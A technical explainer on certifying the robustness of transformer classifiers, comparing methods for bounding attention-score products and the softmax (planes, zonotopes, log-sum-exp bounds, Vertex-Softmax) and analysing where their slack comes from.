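A single plane can give a much looser bound than the pair. At $x=y=1$ the first lower plane equals −3, which would allow a score of −12. Interval multiplication gives −1 per product, so a badly chosen plane can be looser than an interval. But a plane remains a function of the pixels, so later steps can cancel parts of it.

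Exact equality is an extreme case, and how close a real network comes to it depends on the layer. In the first layer, the query of one patch and the key of another depend on different pixels, which vary independently within the ε-box, so the rectangle is exact for any single product between two different patches. Adding up the sixteen products still introduces slack, because all sixteen query coordinates depend on the same pixels. When a patch attends to itself, its query and key share all their pixels, and in later layers the two factors of almost any product can be correlated.

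### One fixed plane

Shi and colleagues built what they describe as the first robustness verifier for transformers. For every product, they use the first lower plane and the first upper plane. They prove that no other plane has a smaller mean gap and that the second planes do equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary. A formula gives these planes directly, whereas an earlier verifier for recurrent networks searched for its planes by gradient descent, which would be slow in a network with so many products.

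They also had to change the order of the computation. CROWN works backwards from the output, and in a transformer each position depends on every other, so the number of coefficient matrices grows with the square of the sequence length. Their method carries linear bounds forwards through the attention layers and backwards through the rest. On reduced models, it certified almost exactly the same radii as a fully backward pass and was five to seven times faster. Part of this speedup comes from perturbing only one or two words of a sentence, which reduces the computation in the forward pass, whereas an ε-box around an image perturbs every patch.

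The tests used classifiers with one to three layers and two collections of labelled opinions, Yelp (customer reviews) and SST (sentences from film reviews). For ten correctly classified sentences from each collection, the verifier searched for the largest change to one word's embedding that it could certify (the certified radius). On one-layer Yelp models, with the change limited separately in each coordinate, the average radius was 0.043, against 0.00031 for interval bounds. With three layers, it was 0.006, against less than a billionth for interval bounds.

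For comparison, the researchers searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that changed the classifier's answer. The average distance to that word was 0.155 for one layer and 0.187 for three, so the certified radius was 27% of this upper limit for one layer and 3% for three. These percentages probably make the verifier look worse than it is, because most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any word, and an attack that could use those points could well succeed at a smaller distance.

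Division hurt certification even more than multiplication did. All the figures above are for models whose layer normalisation subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. With standard normalisation, the certified radius of the one-layer Yelp model fell from 27% of the upper limit to 0.17%. Removing the division lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

### Zonotopes and shared noise

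Another way to track uncertainty is to record which quantities move together. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus fixed multiples of noise symbols, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. Two quantities that contain the same symbol are correlated, and weighted sums preserve this exactly. Multiplying two such quantities gives

$$\Bigl(x_0+\sum_i a_i\varphi_i\Bigr)\Bigl(y_0+\sum_j b_j\varphi_j\Bigr)=x_0y_0+\sum_i (x_0b_i+y_0a_i)\varphi_i+\sum_{i,j}a_ib_j\varphi_i\varphi_j.$$

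The first two parts again have the form of a zonotope. The last part does not, so the verifier must enclose it in an interval and represent it by a new symbol. If $x=y=\varphi$, the product is $\varphi^2$. A verifier that uses the fact that squares lie between 0 and 1 obtains the correct lower limit of 0, while one that treats the product of every pair of symbols as ranging from −1 to 1 still obtains −1. In both cases, later steps treat the new symbol as independent of the image and of every other symbol.

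Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues developed a verifier called DeepT on this basis in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021), with its own steps for dot products and the softmax. An ordinary zonotope suits an ε-box, where each coordinate has its own limit. Their multi-norm zonotope also handles perturbations limited by the sum of the absolute changes or by Euclidean length. They report average certified radii 28 times larger than those of the previous state of the art. They also certified sentences in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms, including some for which trying all the combinations would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

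*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assesses DeepT differently, as much more efficient than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but no better in what it can verify. The two assessments may compare DeepT with different baselines, since Shi and colleagues' 2020 paper contains both a fully backward method and a faster combination of it with a forward pass. The factor of 28 is therefore weak evidence that zonotopes bound products more tightly than planes do.

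### Choosing the plane for each problem

Huang and colleagues also question choosing a fixed plane by its mean gap, which weights every point of the rectangle equally. The certificate depends on the gap at the image where the margin is smallest. Because that image isn't known in advance, the verifier can instead keep a family of valid planes for each product and tune them by gradient ascent on the certificate, as α-CROWN does with the slopes of ReLU bounds.

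They propose two such families. Both are easiest to see in the centred coordinates $s=(x-m_x)/\varepsilon_x$ and $t=(y-m_y)/\varepsilon_y$, which run from −1 to 1. The product $xy$ is then a linear function plus $\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y\,st$, so only $st$ needs a bound. The first family interpolates between the two lower planes:

$$st\ \ge\ \alpha(s+t)-1,\qquad -1\le\alpha\le 1.$$

Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the first lower plane and $\alpha=1$ the second. Every mixture of the two has the same mean gap, $\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$, because the mean gap is linear in $\alpha$ and equal at both ends. The planes differ in how the gap is distributed. The plane with $\alpha=0$ has a largest gap of $2\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$, half that of the two original planes. In the example with $x=y$, this plane raises the lower bound on the score from −12 to −4.

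The second family starts from a curved bound. Among convex quadratic functions below the product, the one with the smallest mean gap is

$$st\ \ge\ \tfrac12(s+t)^2-1.$$

Its gap is $1-(s^2+t^2)/2$. Since $s^2$ and $t^2$ each average 1/3, the mean is 2/3, or $\tfrac23\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$ in the original units. Linear bound propagation cannot carry a quadratic, so the verifier uses a plane that touches it at one point. Because the quadratic is convex, any such tangent plane is a valid lower bound:

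$$st\ \ge\ c(s+t)-\tfrac12c^2-1,\qquad -2\le c\le 2.$$

The smaller mean gap is lost in this step. When $c$ lies between −1 and 1, the tangent plane is parallel to the interpolated plane with $\alpha=c$ and lies $c^2/2$ below it. When $c$ is outside that range, the interpolated plane with $\alpha=1$ or $\alpha=-1$ is at least as high as the tangent plane everywhere on the rectangle. So for a single product, some interpolated plane is always at least as tight as a given tangent plane.

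The experiments mostly agree. Huang and colleagues followed the 2020 study's design, using sentiment classifiers with one to three layers and four heads. They took 20 correctly classified sentences each from Yelp and SST and perturbed one word position at a time, giving 60 test cases for Yelp and 50 for SST. They used binary search to find the largest radius each method could certify. The table compares the average radii with those from the fixed plane when the perturbation to each coordinate has its own limit.

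| Collection | Layers | Change with tangent planes | Change with interpolated planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | +2.7% | +5.0% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.0% | +5.5% |
| Yelp | 3 | +3.9% | +8.7% |
| SST | 1 | −7.5% | +0.6% |
| SST | 2 | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| SST | 3 | +0.5% | +2.9% |

Across all the models and three ways of measuring the perturbation, interpolation increased the average radius by 0.3% to about 10%. At least one of the new methods beat the fixed plane in more than 85% of cases. Most radii therefore grew, usually by a few per cent, although the paper's introduction describes this as verifying 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. At least one of the win counts is wrong, since it lists 54 wins in 50 cases.

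Interpolation sometimes did worse than the fixed plane, even though it includes the fixed plane as a special case, because the tuning problem isn't convex and gradient methods can settle on a poor solution. Tuning also took longer. On three-layer models, a check at one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 for the fixed plane.

A separate test with a fixed perturbation measured the width of the intervals after each dot product of a three-layer model. The advantage of the tuned planes increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if narrower intervals in one layer shrink the rectangles in the next.

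### Fusing both planes through a ReLU

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, started from the pair of planes instead. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two lower planes, the higher of them at each point is

$$\max(L_1,L_2)=L_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(L_2-L_1).$$

This bound is tighter than either plane, but it has a crease, and keeping both pieces for every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially. Writing the crease as a ReLU allows the standard relaxation, which bounds the ReLU from below by the line $\alpha z$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The bound then becomes $(1-\alpha)L_1+\alpha L_2$. This is the interpolated family with a different scale for $\alpha$, so the two groups reached the same set of planes independently.

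The tool, BuFFeT, comes in two versions. One tunes every $\alpha$ by gradient descent, and the other applies CROWN's area rule, which compares how far the ReLU's input interval extends above and below zero. Over the rectangle, $L_2-L_1$ equals $2\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y(s+t)$, which always ranges from $-4\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$ to $4\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$. With the intervals in the published formulas, the two sides are always equal, so the rule gives no basis for choosing $\alpha$. The measured differences must therefore come from how the software breaks ties or from a different calculation of the range.

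The evaluation was larger than that of Huang and colleagues. It covered ten sentiment classifiers, five each for SST and Yelp: standard models with one, two, three and six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Each classifier had 140 verification tasks, 1,400 in all. Every task perturbed one word and limited the sum of the absolute changes to its embedding. With one layer, both versions performed about as well as the fixed plane on SST and slightly better on Yelp. With six layers, the rule certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the fixed plane did on individual tasks, and the tuned version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. Typical gains were smaller. The tuned version did worse than the fixed plane on one task, and the rule did worse on several.

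The rule increased the running time by 10% to 70%. Tuning took 34 to 97 times as long as the fixed plane. For six-layer SST models, finding the largest certified radius took 11 seconds on average with the fixed plane, 13 with the rule and 974 with tuning. Some of that time was avoidable, because tuning started from random values of $\alpha$. In one plotted run, it needed about 600 steps to match the fixed plane. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the fixed plane's values in future.

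A smaller experiment in the same paper used the three-layer SST model at a fixed perturbation radius. Tuning the planes raised the lower bound on the margin by an average of 0.46%, a tighter softmax bound raised it by 1.18%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%. The choice of plane made little difference at that depth, and the large gains came from deeper models on which the fixed plane certified much smaller radii.

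Both 2026 comparisons tested sentiment classifiers rather than image classifiers. This matters because an image perturbation changes all the patches at once. Huang and colleagues left out tests with more than three perturbed words because the certified radii became too small to compare methods. But they point out that one attention layer spreads a change in a single word to every position, so in deeper layers every position is already perturbed, as it is with images.

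A verifier can also tighten the planes by making the rectangle smaller. Cutting the interval of $x$ in half halves both $\varepsilon_x$ and the mean gap on each side. The 2024 branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues uses such cuts on the products in vision transformers and picks the cutting points in advance to minimise the total gap between the lower and upper bounds.

### Keeping the product as a quadratic

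If the rectangle is not cut, tuning cannot raise the lower bound in the example with $x=y$ above −4. To do better, a verifier has to track the two factors' dependence on the same pixels. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained polynomial zonotopes, which can contain products of noise symbols as well as single symbols. If $x=y=\varphi$, the verifier stores the product as $\varphi^2$ and obtains the correct lower limit of 0 for the whole score.

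Without normalisation before the first attention layer, a score in that layer is an exact quadratic function of the input perturbation. Zhang and colleagues bound it by taking the worst case of each term separately, with squares between 0 and 1 and products of different symbols between −1 and 1. The bound is fast to compute and always valid, but not always exact. Finding the exact minimum of a quadratic function over a box is NP-hard.

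They use the method to check whether the token that receives the most attention stays the same under every permitted perturbation, which is a narrower question than robustness. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so comparing scores is enough. They checked 160 queries at each of six radii on the first layer of a small synthetic transformer, with every token perturbed. The share of queries the method certified equaled the share that random sampling and PGD failed to refute, so there was no measurable slack. CROWN's certified share was lower by 7.5 to more than 40 percentage points, and by about 28 points on average.

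This is the clearest evidence so far that correlation, rather than the choice of plane, accounts for most of the slack in first-layer scores. But it does not isolate the correlation within single products, because each check compares two scores that share a query, and CROWN also loses part of the connection between them. The experiment also stops at the attention weights, so it does not certify the classifier's answer.

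Multiplying a quantity with $h_1$ terms by one with $h_2$ terms produces $h_1h_2$ new terms, so the number of terms grows quickly. In a CIFAR-10 model with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, each patch has 48 colour values, so a first-layer score between two patches contains 2,304 products of pixel changes. The next layer's queries and keys would already contain such products before the verifier multiplied them. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep only the largest product terms and enclose the rest in intervals. Keeping none of them amounts to interval arithmetic, and they report that keeping 16 was enough for nearly exact results.

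For deeper layers, they replace the preceding layers with a linear approximation around the original input and add a remainder for its error. Their main experiments estimate this remainder from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The estimate could still be too small, so the results for deeper layers are not strict proofs, although no attack in their tests contradicted one. The paper also gives a proved formula for the remainder, but it is much looser.

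## Bounds on the softmax

After bounding the attention scores, a verifier has to propagate those bounds through the softmax. A ReLU has one input, so two lines are enough to enclose its graph, but an attention weight depends on every score in its row. It rises with its own score and falls when any other score rises. The weights also add up to one, so none of them can change alone.

A row with $K$ patches contributes $\sum_j c_j a_j$ to the margin, where $a_j$ is the attention weight on patch $j$ and $c_j$ is the amount the margin gains per unit of that weight. For example, a row with three patches and coefficients −1, 0 and 1 contributes $-a_1+a_3$. If each of the row's three scores can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, the verifier needs a lower bound on $-a_1+a_3$ that holds for all such scores.

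The simplest approach gives each weight its own interval. A weight is largest when its score is at the top of its interval and the others are at the bottom of theirs, so the largest value here is $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+2e^{-0.5})\approx 0.576$. The reverse arrangement gives the smallest value, about 0.155. Combining the largest $a_1$ with the smallest $a_3$ gives a lower bound of −0.421.

No scores in the box produce that combination. The first weight reaches 0.576 only if the second score is −0.5, but the third weight falls to 0.155 only if the second score is 0.5. Requiring the weights to add up to one doesn't rule the combination out, because a second weight of 0.269 brings the total to one and lies within its own interval. The ratio between the weights does rule it out, because the first weight would be 3.7 times the third, and scores that differ by at most 1 allow a ratio of at most $e\approx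 2.72$.

The number of patches does not in itself make these intervals wide. Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that if no score interval is wider than $\Delta$, every weight stays within a factor $e^{\Delta}$ of its value when all scores are at their interval midpoints, regardless of the row's length. With $\Delta=0.1$, no weight can rise more than about 10.5% above that value.

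### Exponential, sum and reciprocal

The 2020 verifier of Shi and colleagues splits the softmax into steps it can already bound. It exponentiates each score, sums the results, takes the reciprocal of the sum and multiplies that reciprocal by one of the exponentials. The exponential and the reciprocal are convex functions of one variable, so a chord bounds each from above and a tangent from below. The last step multiplies two uncertain quantities, so it needs the planes from the previous section.

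Bonaert and colleagues avoid that product by dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_1}$:

$$a_1=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne 1}e^{s_j-s_1}}.$$

Their verifier also constrains the weights to add up to one, unlike the 2020 method. The 2026 tool of Liu and colleagues, whose main contribution concerns products, still bounds the exponential and the reciprocal separately.

The slack from each step carries over to the next. In the example, every difference $s_j-s_1$ lies between −1 and 1. At a difference of 0, the chord above the exponential is at 1.54, while the exponential is 1. Ataei bounds this gap by $w^2/8$ times the exponential at the upper end of an interval of width $w$, so on narrow intervals the bound roughly quadruples when the width doubles.

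The tangent causes more trouble. It has to stay non-negative so that the sum stays positive, and the standard choice here is the line $1+s_j-s_1$, which reaches 0 where the exponential is 0.37. The resulting lower bound on the denominator is 1, although its true minimum is 1.74. The chord above the reciprocal has to cover this larger range of denominators, so the upper bound on $a_1$ is 1.0 instead of 0.576.

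Even at the centre of the box, where all three weights equal one third, this upper bound is 0.689, which is looser than the constant bound of 0.576. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same weakness on randomly generated score boxes. For weights that tend to be small, the average error of the linear upper bound was at least ten times that of a constant bound.

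### Curved bounds and the log-sum-exp form

Wei and colleagues put off the linear step. A sum of exponentials is already convex, so it can serve as its own lower bound without any tangent, and so can the reciprocal. Only the opposite sides need chords. If $\underline a$ and $\overline a$ are the ends of the exact interval for $a_1$, the new upper bound is

$$a_1\le \overline a+\underline a-\overline a\,\underline a\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne1}e^{s_j-s_1}\Bigr).$$

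The matching lower bound is the reciprocal of the denominator after each exponential in it is replaced by a chord. Wei and colleagues prove that both bounds are at least as tight as the linear ones everywhere in the box.

A second pair of bounds starts from the logarithm of the weight:

$$\log a_1=-\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne1}e^{s_j-s_1}\Bigr).$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials, known as log-sum-exp, is convex. Its negative is therefore concave and needs no relaxation from above. To get an upper bound on $a_1$ itself, the verifier has to undo the logarithm, which takes one more exponential and one chord. For the lower bound, it keeps the numerator of the softmax and replaces only the exponentials in the denominator with their chords $\bar e_j$:

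$$a_1\ \ge\ \frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_j \bar e_j(s_j)}.$$

This is valid because the chords can only make the denominator larger.

The log-sum-exp upper bound is never looser than the curved upper bound from the reciprocal, and in the random tests its average error was consistently about half as large. When a row has more than two scores, neither lower bound is always tighter, although the log-sum-exp one usually was. Wei and colleagues also give a variant that measures every score relative to the largest one. The variant did better when the largest weight was above roughly 0.9, and the original did better when it was below about 0.8.

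For linear bound propagation, the verifier finally replaces each curved bound with a tangent plane, as it does with the quadratic bounds on products. The method makes the softmax linear once, at the end, instead of at each step. In the example, with the planes touching at the centre of the box, the published formulas give these bounds:

| Method | Bounds on a weight at the centre (true value 0.333) | Lower bound on $-a_1+a_3$ over the box |
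|---|---|---|
| Separate interval for each weight | 0.155 to 0.576 | −0.421 |
| Linear bounds at every step | 0.227 to 0.689 | −0.887 |
| Tangents to the reciprocal form | 0.245 to 0.463 | −0.468 |
| Tangents to the log-sum-exp form | 0.296 to 0.400 | −0.421 |

At the centre of the box, the log-sum-exp planes leave a range a quarter as wide as the intervals do. Over the whole box they do no better, because the gap between a tangent and its curve grows towards the corners. The planes still have an advantage over fixed intervals because later steps can cancel parts of them, as with the planes around a product.

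The tighter planes help some networks much more than others. For one sentiment classifier, all the methods certified the same 68.8% of sentences at the smallest perturbation radius, and at the largest, the tighter planes raised the share from 26.4% to 28.2%. The gains on small image classifiers were far larger, up to 41.6 percentage points. Wei and colleagues believe the step-by-step method does worse because its errors accumulate.

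A convex solver can also use the curved bounds directly, without tangents. Wei and colleagues tried this on groups of five classifiers for digits, with a softmax at the output, to bound how poor the predicted probabilities could become. At a radius of 4/256, the bound on the average penalty fell from 0.726 to 0.690, but the time per image rose from about 11 seconds to 92. They used a general-purpose solver, so a specialised one might narrow the difference in time.

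All these methods bound one weight at a time. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) presents a verification method for neural controllers. The method also uses the log-sum-exp form, but it expresses the weights in terms of the same noise symbols, so the verifier can bound a difference such as $a_1-a_3$ directly instead of combining two separate worst cases.

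### Bounding the softmax in one step

In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) look for a plane above and a plane below the whole softmax without splitting it up. Each weight is an S-shaped function of any one score, convex on one side of its midpoint and concave on the other. Standard relaxations of such curves have three cases, depending on where the interval lies relative to the midpoint. Applying them to all $K$ scores together would give up to $3^K$ combinations of cases.

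GaLileo avoids them by choosing the slope in each direction separately, which takes only $2K$ cases. It first reverses the sign of every score except the weight's own, so that the weight rises in all $K$ variables. The lower plane starts at the corner of the box where the weight is smallest. Its slope in each variable is the smaller of the softmax's slope at that corner and the slope of the chord along the edge of the box. The upper plane starts at the opposite corner and follows the same rule.

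The paper describes GaLileo as using the dependencies among the softmax's inputs, which refers to how the scores jointly determine a weight. Its planes still have to hold over the whole score box, including any combinations of scores that the network cannot produce.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared it with the 2020 verifier of Shi and colleagues on sentiment classifiers with 3 to 12 layers, using ten sentences for each. Its average certified radius was 1.00 to 2.91 times as large, with similar running times. The gain was at most 9% for three-layer SST models and largest for six-layer Yelp models. The abstract reports a maximum ratio of 3.24, higher than any in the main results.

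These gains need checking, because the printed formulas do not always give valid bounds. In the example, the upper plane for $a_1$ equals 0.576 at one corner, with slopes of 0.243 for the weight's own score and 0.122 for each of the other two. At the opposite corner, where each score is lower by 1, the plane falls to 0.089, below the true weight of 0.155.

The paper's general theorem uses more conservative slopes, but they also fail at this corner, giving 0.110. The error is in the proof, which attributes the function's entire increase to each variable, although the variables share that increase. If the software uses the printed slopes, some of the additional certified radius may be invalid. A tangent to one of Wei and colleagues' curved bounds also bounds the softmax in one step, and it is valid by convexity.

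### The exact minimum over a score box

Every method so far, apart from the zonotopes, bounds the weights first and then applies the coefficients. Vertex-Softmax, an algorithm by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, instead finds the exact minimum of $\sum_j c_j a_j$ over the score box without bounding any weight.

Let score $s_j$ lie between $l_j$ and $u_j$, and write $y_j=e^{s_j}$. Each $y_j$ then ranges independently from $L_j=e^{l_j}$ to $U_j=e^{u_j}$, and the quantity to minimise is

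$$F=\frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

This is an average of the coefficients in which patch $j$ counts in proportion to $y_j$. Hold all the $y$ values fixed except $y_i$, and write $A=\sum_{j\ne i}c_jy_j$ and $D=\sum_{j\ne i}y_j$ for the other terms. Then

$$F=\frac{c_iy_i+A}{y_i+D},\qquad \frac{dF}{dy_i}=\frac{c_iD-A}{(y_i+D)^2}.$$

The numerator of the derivative does not contain $y_i$, so its sign stays the same as $y_i$ moves across its interval. $F$ therefore increases, decreases or stays constant over the whole interval, and it is smallest at one of the ends. Starting from any minimum of $F$, we can move the scores one at a time to whichever end gives the lower value. No move increases $F$, so the corner we reach is also a minimum.

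A box has $2^K$ corners, which for 49 patches is about $5.6\times10^{14}$. Most of them cannot be the minimum. Let $\rho$ be the smallest value of $F$. At every point of the box $F\ge\rho$, and multiplying by the positive denominator gives

$$\sum_j (c_j-\rho)\,y_j\ \ge\ 0,$$

with equality where $F=\rho$. A minimum of $F$ is therefore also a minimum of this sum, whose terms can be minimised separately. If $c_j<\rho$, the term is smallest with $y_j$ at its upper end. If $c_j>\rho$, it is smallest at the lower end. If $c_j=\rho$, the term is zero in any case, and we may choose the upper end.

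So some minimum has the upper scores on exactly those patches whose coefficient is at most $\rho$. The verifier doesn't know $\rho$ in advance, but once it has sorted the coefficients from smallest to largest, these patches are the first $m$ in the list for some $m$ from 0 to $K$. That leaves $K+1$ candidates:

$$F_m=\frac{\sum_{j\le m}c_jU_j+\sum_{j>m}c_jL_j}{\sum_{j\le m}U_j+\sum_{j>m}L_j},\qquad m=0,1,\dots,K.$$

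Ataei derives the same rule from the derivative of $F$ with respect to the $j$-th score, $a_j(c_j-F)$. Raising that score lowers $F$ exactly when its coefficient $c_j$ is below the current average $F$.

In the example, $L=e^{-0.5}\approx0.607$ and $U=e^{0.5}\approx1.649$ for every patch, and the coefficients are already in order.

| Scores at 0.5 | Numerator | Denominator | $F_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
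| none | 0 | 1.820 | 0 |
| first | −1.042 | 2.862 | −0.364 |
| first and second | −1.042 | 3.904 | −0.267 |
| all three | 0 | 4.946 | 0 |

The exact minimum is −0.364, compared with −0.421 from separate intervals. The second score is now fixed at −0.5, so the third weight is 0.212 instead of 0.155.

Sorting takes $O(K\log K)$ operations. One pass from the left then accumulates the sums of $U_j$ and $c_jU_j$, and one from the right accumulates the sums of $L_j$ and $c_jL_j$. Each candidate then needs only a few additions and one division, so the total running time is $O(K\log K)$. Before taking exponentials, the program subtracts the largest upper score from every score, which prevents overflow without changing the ratios. For 16 patches, the program took about 0.0004 seconds, compared with 0.11 seconds for trying every corner, and the answers agreed to within $5\times10^{-7}$.

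Mathematicians have long known that a ratio of this kind has its minimum over a box at a corner, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi credit that part to work from 1967. Their contribution is the reduction to $K+1$ candidates and its use in a verifier, which they call Vertex-CROWN. The verifier first bounds the margin from below by a constant plus one weighted sum for each attention row:

$$\text{margin}\ \ge\ b+\sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}z_{ij}.$$

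The coefficients $z_{ij}$ still depend on the image, because the values do. Since attention weights are never negative, replacing each $z_{ij}$ with a lower bound cannot raise the sum. For every attention head and every rival class, the verifier makes that replacement, solves each row exactly and adds up the results. For a model with layers after the attention step, it also runs ordinary CROWN and keeps the higher of the two certificates.

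In a one-layer digit model with a feed-forward block, the exact step (sorting and comparing candidates) took about 0.02% of the running time, while bounding the scores, the values and the rest of the network took about 90%.

### The limit set by separate score intervals

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove an optimality result. Let $G$ be any procedure that receives only the coefficients $c$ and the interval ends $l$ and $u$, and returns a lower bound valid for every set of scores in the box $\mathcal B$. Then

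$$G(c,l,u)\ \le\ \min_{s\in\mathcal B}F(s).$$

No sound method that uses only the coefficients and separate score intervals can give a tighter lower bound than Vertex-Softmax. Vertex-Softmax returns the minimum of $F$ over the box, and a sound bound must also hold at the scores that attain this minimum. The result holds for every set of coefficients and every box, not just on average or in the worst case.

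In the example, any such method that returned −0.36 would be unsound, whatever chords, tangents or cutting planes it used. No sound method can get a tighter softmax bound from the same information. In a synthetic comparison, Vertex-Softmax gave a higher average bound than the log-sum-exp bounds and a reimplementation of GaLileo at every number of patches where those methods ran.

The optimality result assumes that the coefficients are fixed numbers. When they come from values that change with the image, Ataei shows that using separate ranges for scores and values imposes a similar limit. For example, a patch might move only along a line on which its score rises as its value falls, or over a square on which the two vary independently. The score and value ranges are the same in both cases, but the square allows a worse output. A method that uses only the ranges has to allow for that output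 in both cases.

Methods that keep more information can do better than Vertex-Softmax. α-CROWN's linear bounds retain some of the connection between scores, values and pixels. On a model with several heads and a residual connection, α-CROWN certified more images at the smaller of two radii, while Vertex-CROWN certified more at the larger radius.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also measured the remaining slack on tiny networks with a single attention row, where a dense grid of inputs gives a close estimate of the true minimum. Solving the softmax exactly raised the lower bound by an average of 0.048 over the log-sum-exp method. The slack that was left averaged 0.205, all of it from reducing the scores and values to separate ranges.

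Ataei's complexity results also suggest that the softmax is not what makes verification hard. Over a score box, finding the worst case takes little more than a sort. But if the patches vary in boxes and a query varies together with a key, deciding whether the output can reach a given threshold is NP-hard, even with two patches and fixed values. If the score between those two patches ranges over an interval whose length is between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can bound the worst case of every such head to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. With a fixed query, as for the class token in the first layer, the exact worst case of a single head is again quick to compute, even when scores and values depend on the same pixels.

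## Information lost between the steps of an attention layer

Suppose an attention row has two scores that are always equal and range from −1 to 1. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so both attention weights are always 0.5. But a verifier that gives each score its own interval must also allow a first score of 1 with a second score of −1. Over this score box, each weight ranges from about 0.12 to 0.88. If the row contributes the second weight minus the first to the margin, its true contribution is 0, but the lowest contribution over the box is about −0.76.

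The two intervals are exact, and Vertex-Softmax, the sorting method from the previous section, finds the exact minimum over the box. The resulting bound is still loose because the verifier passes only the two intervals from one step to the next and discards the fact that the scores are equal. It loses relationships between values in this way at several points in an attention layer.

### Scores that share a query

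All the scores in a row contain the same query, so the difference between two of them is

$$s_{ij}-s_{ir}=\frac{q_i\cdot(k_j-k_r)}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Bounding each attention score with a separate interval loses the fact that the scores depend on the same query. If two keys are fixed at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the query's coordinates change by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, each at most 0.1 in size, then the scores change by $3\delta_1+\delta_2$ and $3\delta_1-\delta_2$, ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Each score can therefore move by up to 0.4. The $3\delta_1$ term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so their difference changes by $2\delta_2$, which is at most 0.2. Separate intervals would allow it to change by 0.8.

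Attention scores can reach less of the box that bounds them when a row has more scores. If only the query varies and it has length 16, the scores for 49 patches lie in a slice of the 49-dimensional box that has at most 16 dimensions.

Unlike Vertex-CROWN, which keeps none of this information, CROWN keeps some, because shared terms such as $3\delta_1$ can cancel in its linear bounds on the scores. However, its planes around the softmax must be valid over the whole score box, including impossible combinations of scores, which makes them looser.

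### Values, rows and residual connections

An attention weight and the value it multiplies come from the same patch, so they also move together. An example by Ataei, with its signs reversed to give a lower bound, shows what a verifier loses by separating them. One patch has a fixed score of 0 and a fixed value of 1. The other has score $t/2$ and value $2t$, where $t$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If $a$ is the weight on the moving patch, the output is

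$$1-a\,(1-2t),\qquad a=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t/2}}.$$

The output reaches its minimum, 0.124, at $t=-0.5$, where the moving patch has value −1 and weight 0.438. A verifier that bounds the value and the weight separately combines the value −1 with the largest possible weight, 0.562. This gives a lower bound of −0.124, so the verifier cannot certify that the output stays positive.

Adding up separate bounds for each row loses more information. In a model with 16 patches and four heads, Vertex-CROWN solves 64 separate minimisations for every rival class, and each may have its worst case at a different image. If changing a pixel's brightness changes one row's contribution by $t$ and another's by $-t$, with $t$ between −1 and 1, the two changes always cancel, but the separate minima add up to −2. A one-layer model that classifies from the class token alone uses only one row per head, so fewer rows can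 have conflicting worst cases.

A residual connection adds the layer's input to the attention output, and both depend on the same pixels. Suppose the input is $x$, between −1 and 1, and attention contributes $-x/2$. The sum is $x/2$, which is at least −0.5, but bounding the two terms separately gives −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. CROWN can account for the cancellation as long as its bound on the attention output is still a linear function of the pixels, but Vertex-CROWN can't because it has already reduced that output to a number.

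This trade-off may explain why Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi got mixed results on a model with several heads and a residual connection. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each method certified.

| Perturbation radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | 33.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% |

At the smaller radius, α-CROWN also had by far the best average lower bound on the margin, −0.46 against −2.63 for Vertex-CROWN. At the larger radius, Vertex-CROWN had the better bound, −13.1 against −16.3 for α-CROWN. The planes that bound the softmax loosen quickly as the score box widens, so at the larger radius exact optimisation over the box probably gains more than it loses by missing cancellation.

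### Measuring the losses separately

The grid tests by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi on tiny networks, mentioned in the previous section, also covered networks with two attention rows or a feed-forward block. All the networks had two inputs, and the perturbation radius was 0.2. The first column of numbers gives the slack that Vertex-Softmax removed compared with the log-sum-exp bounds on the softmax. The other columns give the remaining slack, averaged over several random networks.

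| Network | Removed by exact softmax | Left: score box | Left: values | Left: separate rows | Left: feed-forward block | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention row | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.157 | – | – | 0.205 |
| Two rows with a residual connection | 0.168 | 0.228 | – | 0.151 | – | 0.379 |
| ReLU block after attention | – | – | – | – | 0.625 | 0.625 |

In both attention tests, the slack that remained was more than twice what the exact softmax had removed. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that the main sources are loose bounds on the values and, where there is one, the feed-forward block. Their conclusion about values rests on the one-row network, where loose value bounds account for 77% of the remaining slack. On the two-row network, the score box accounts for 60%, and the paper lists no separate loss from values.

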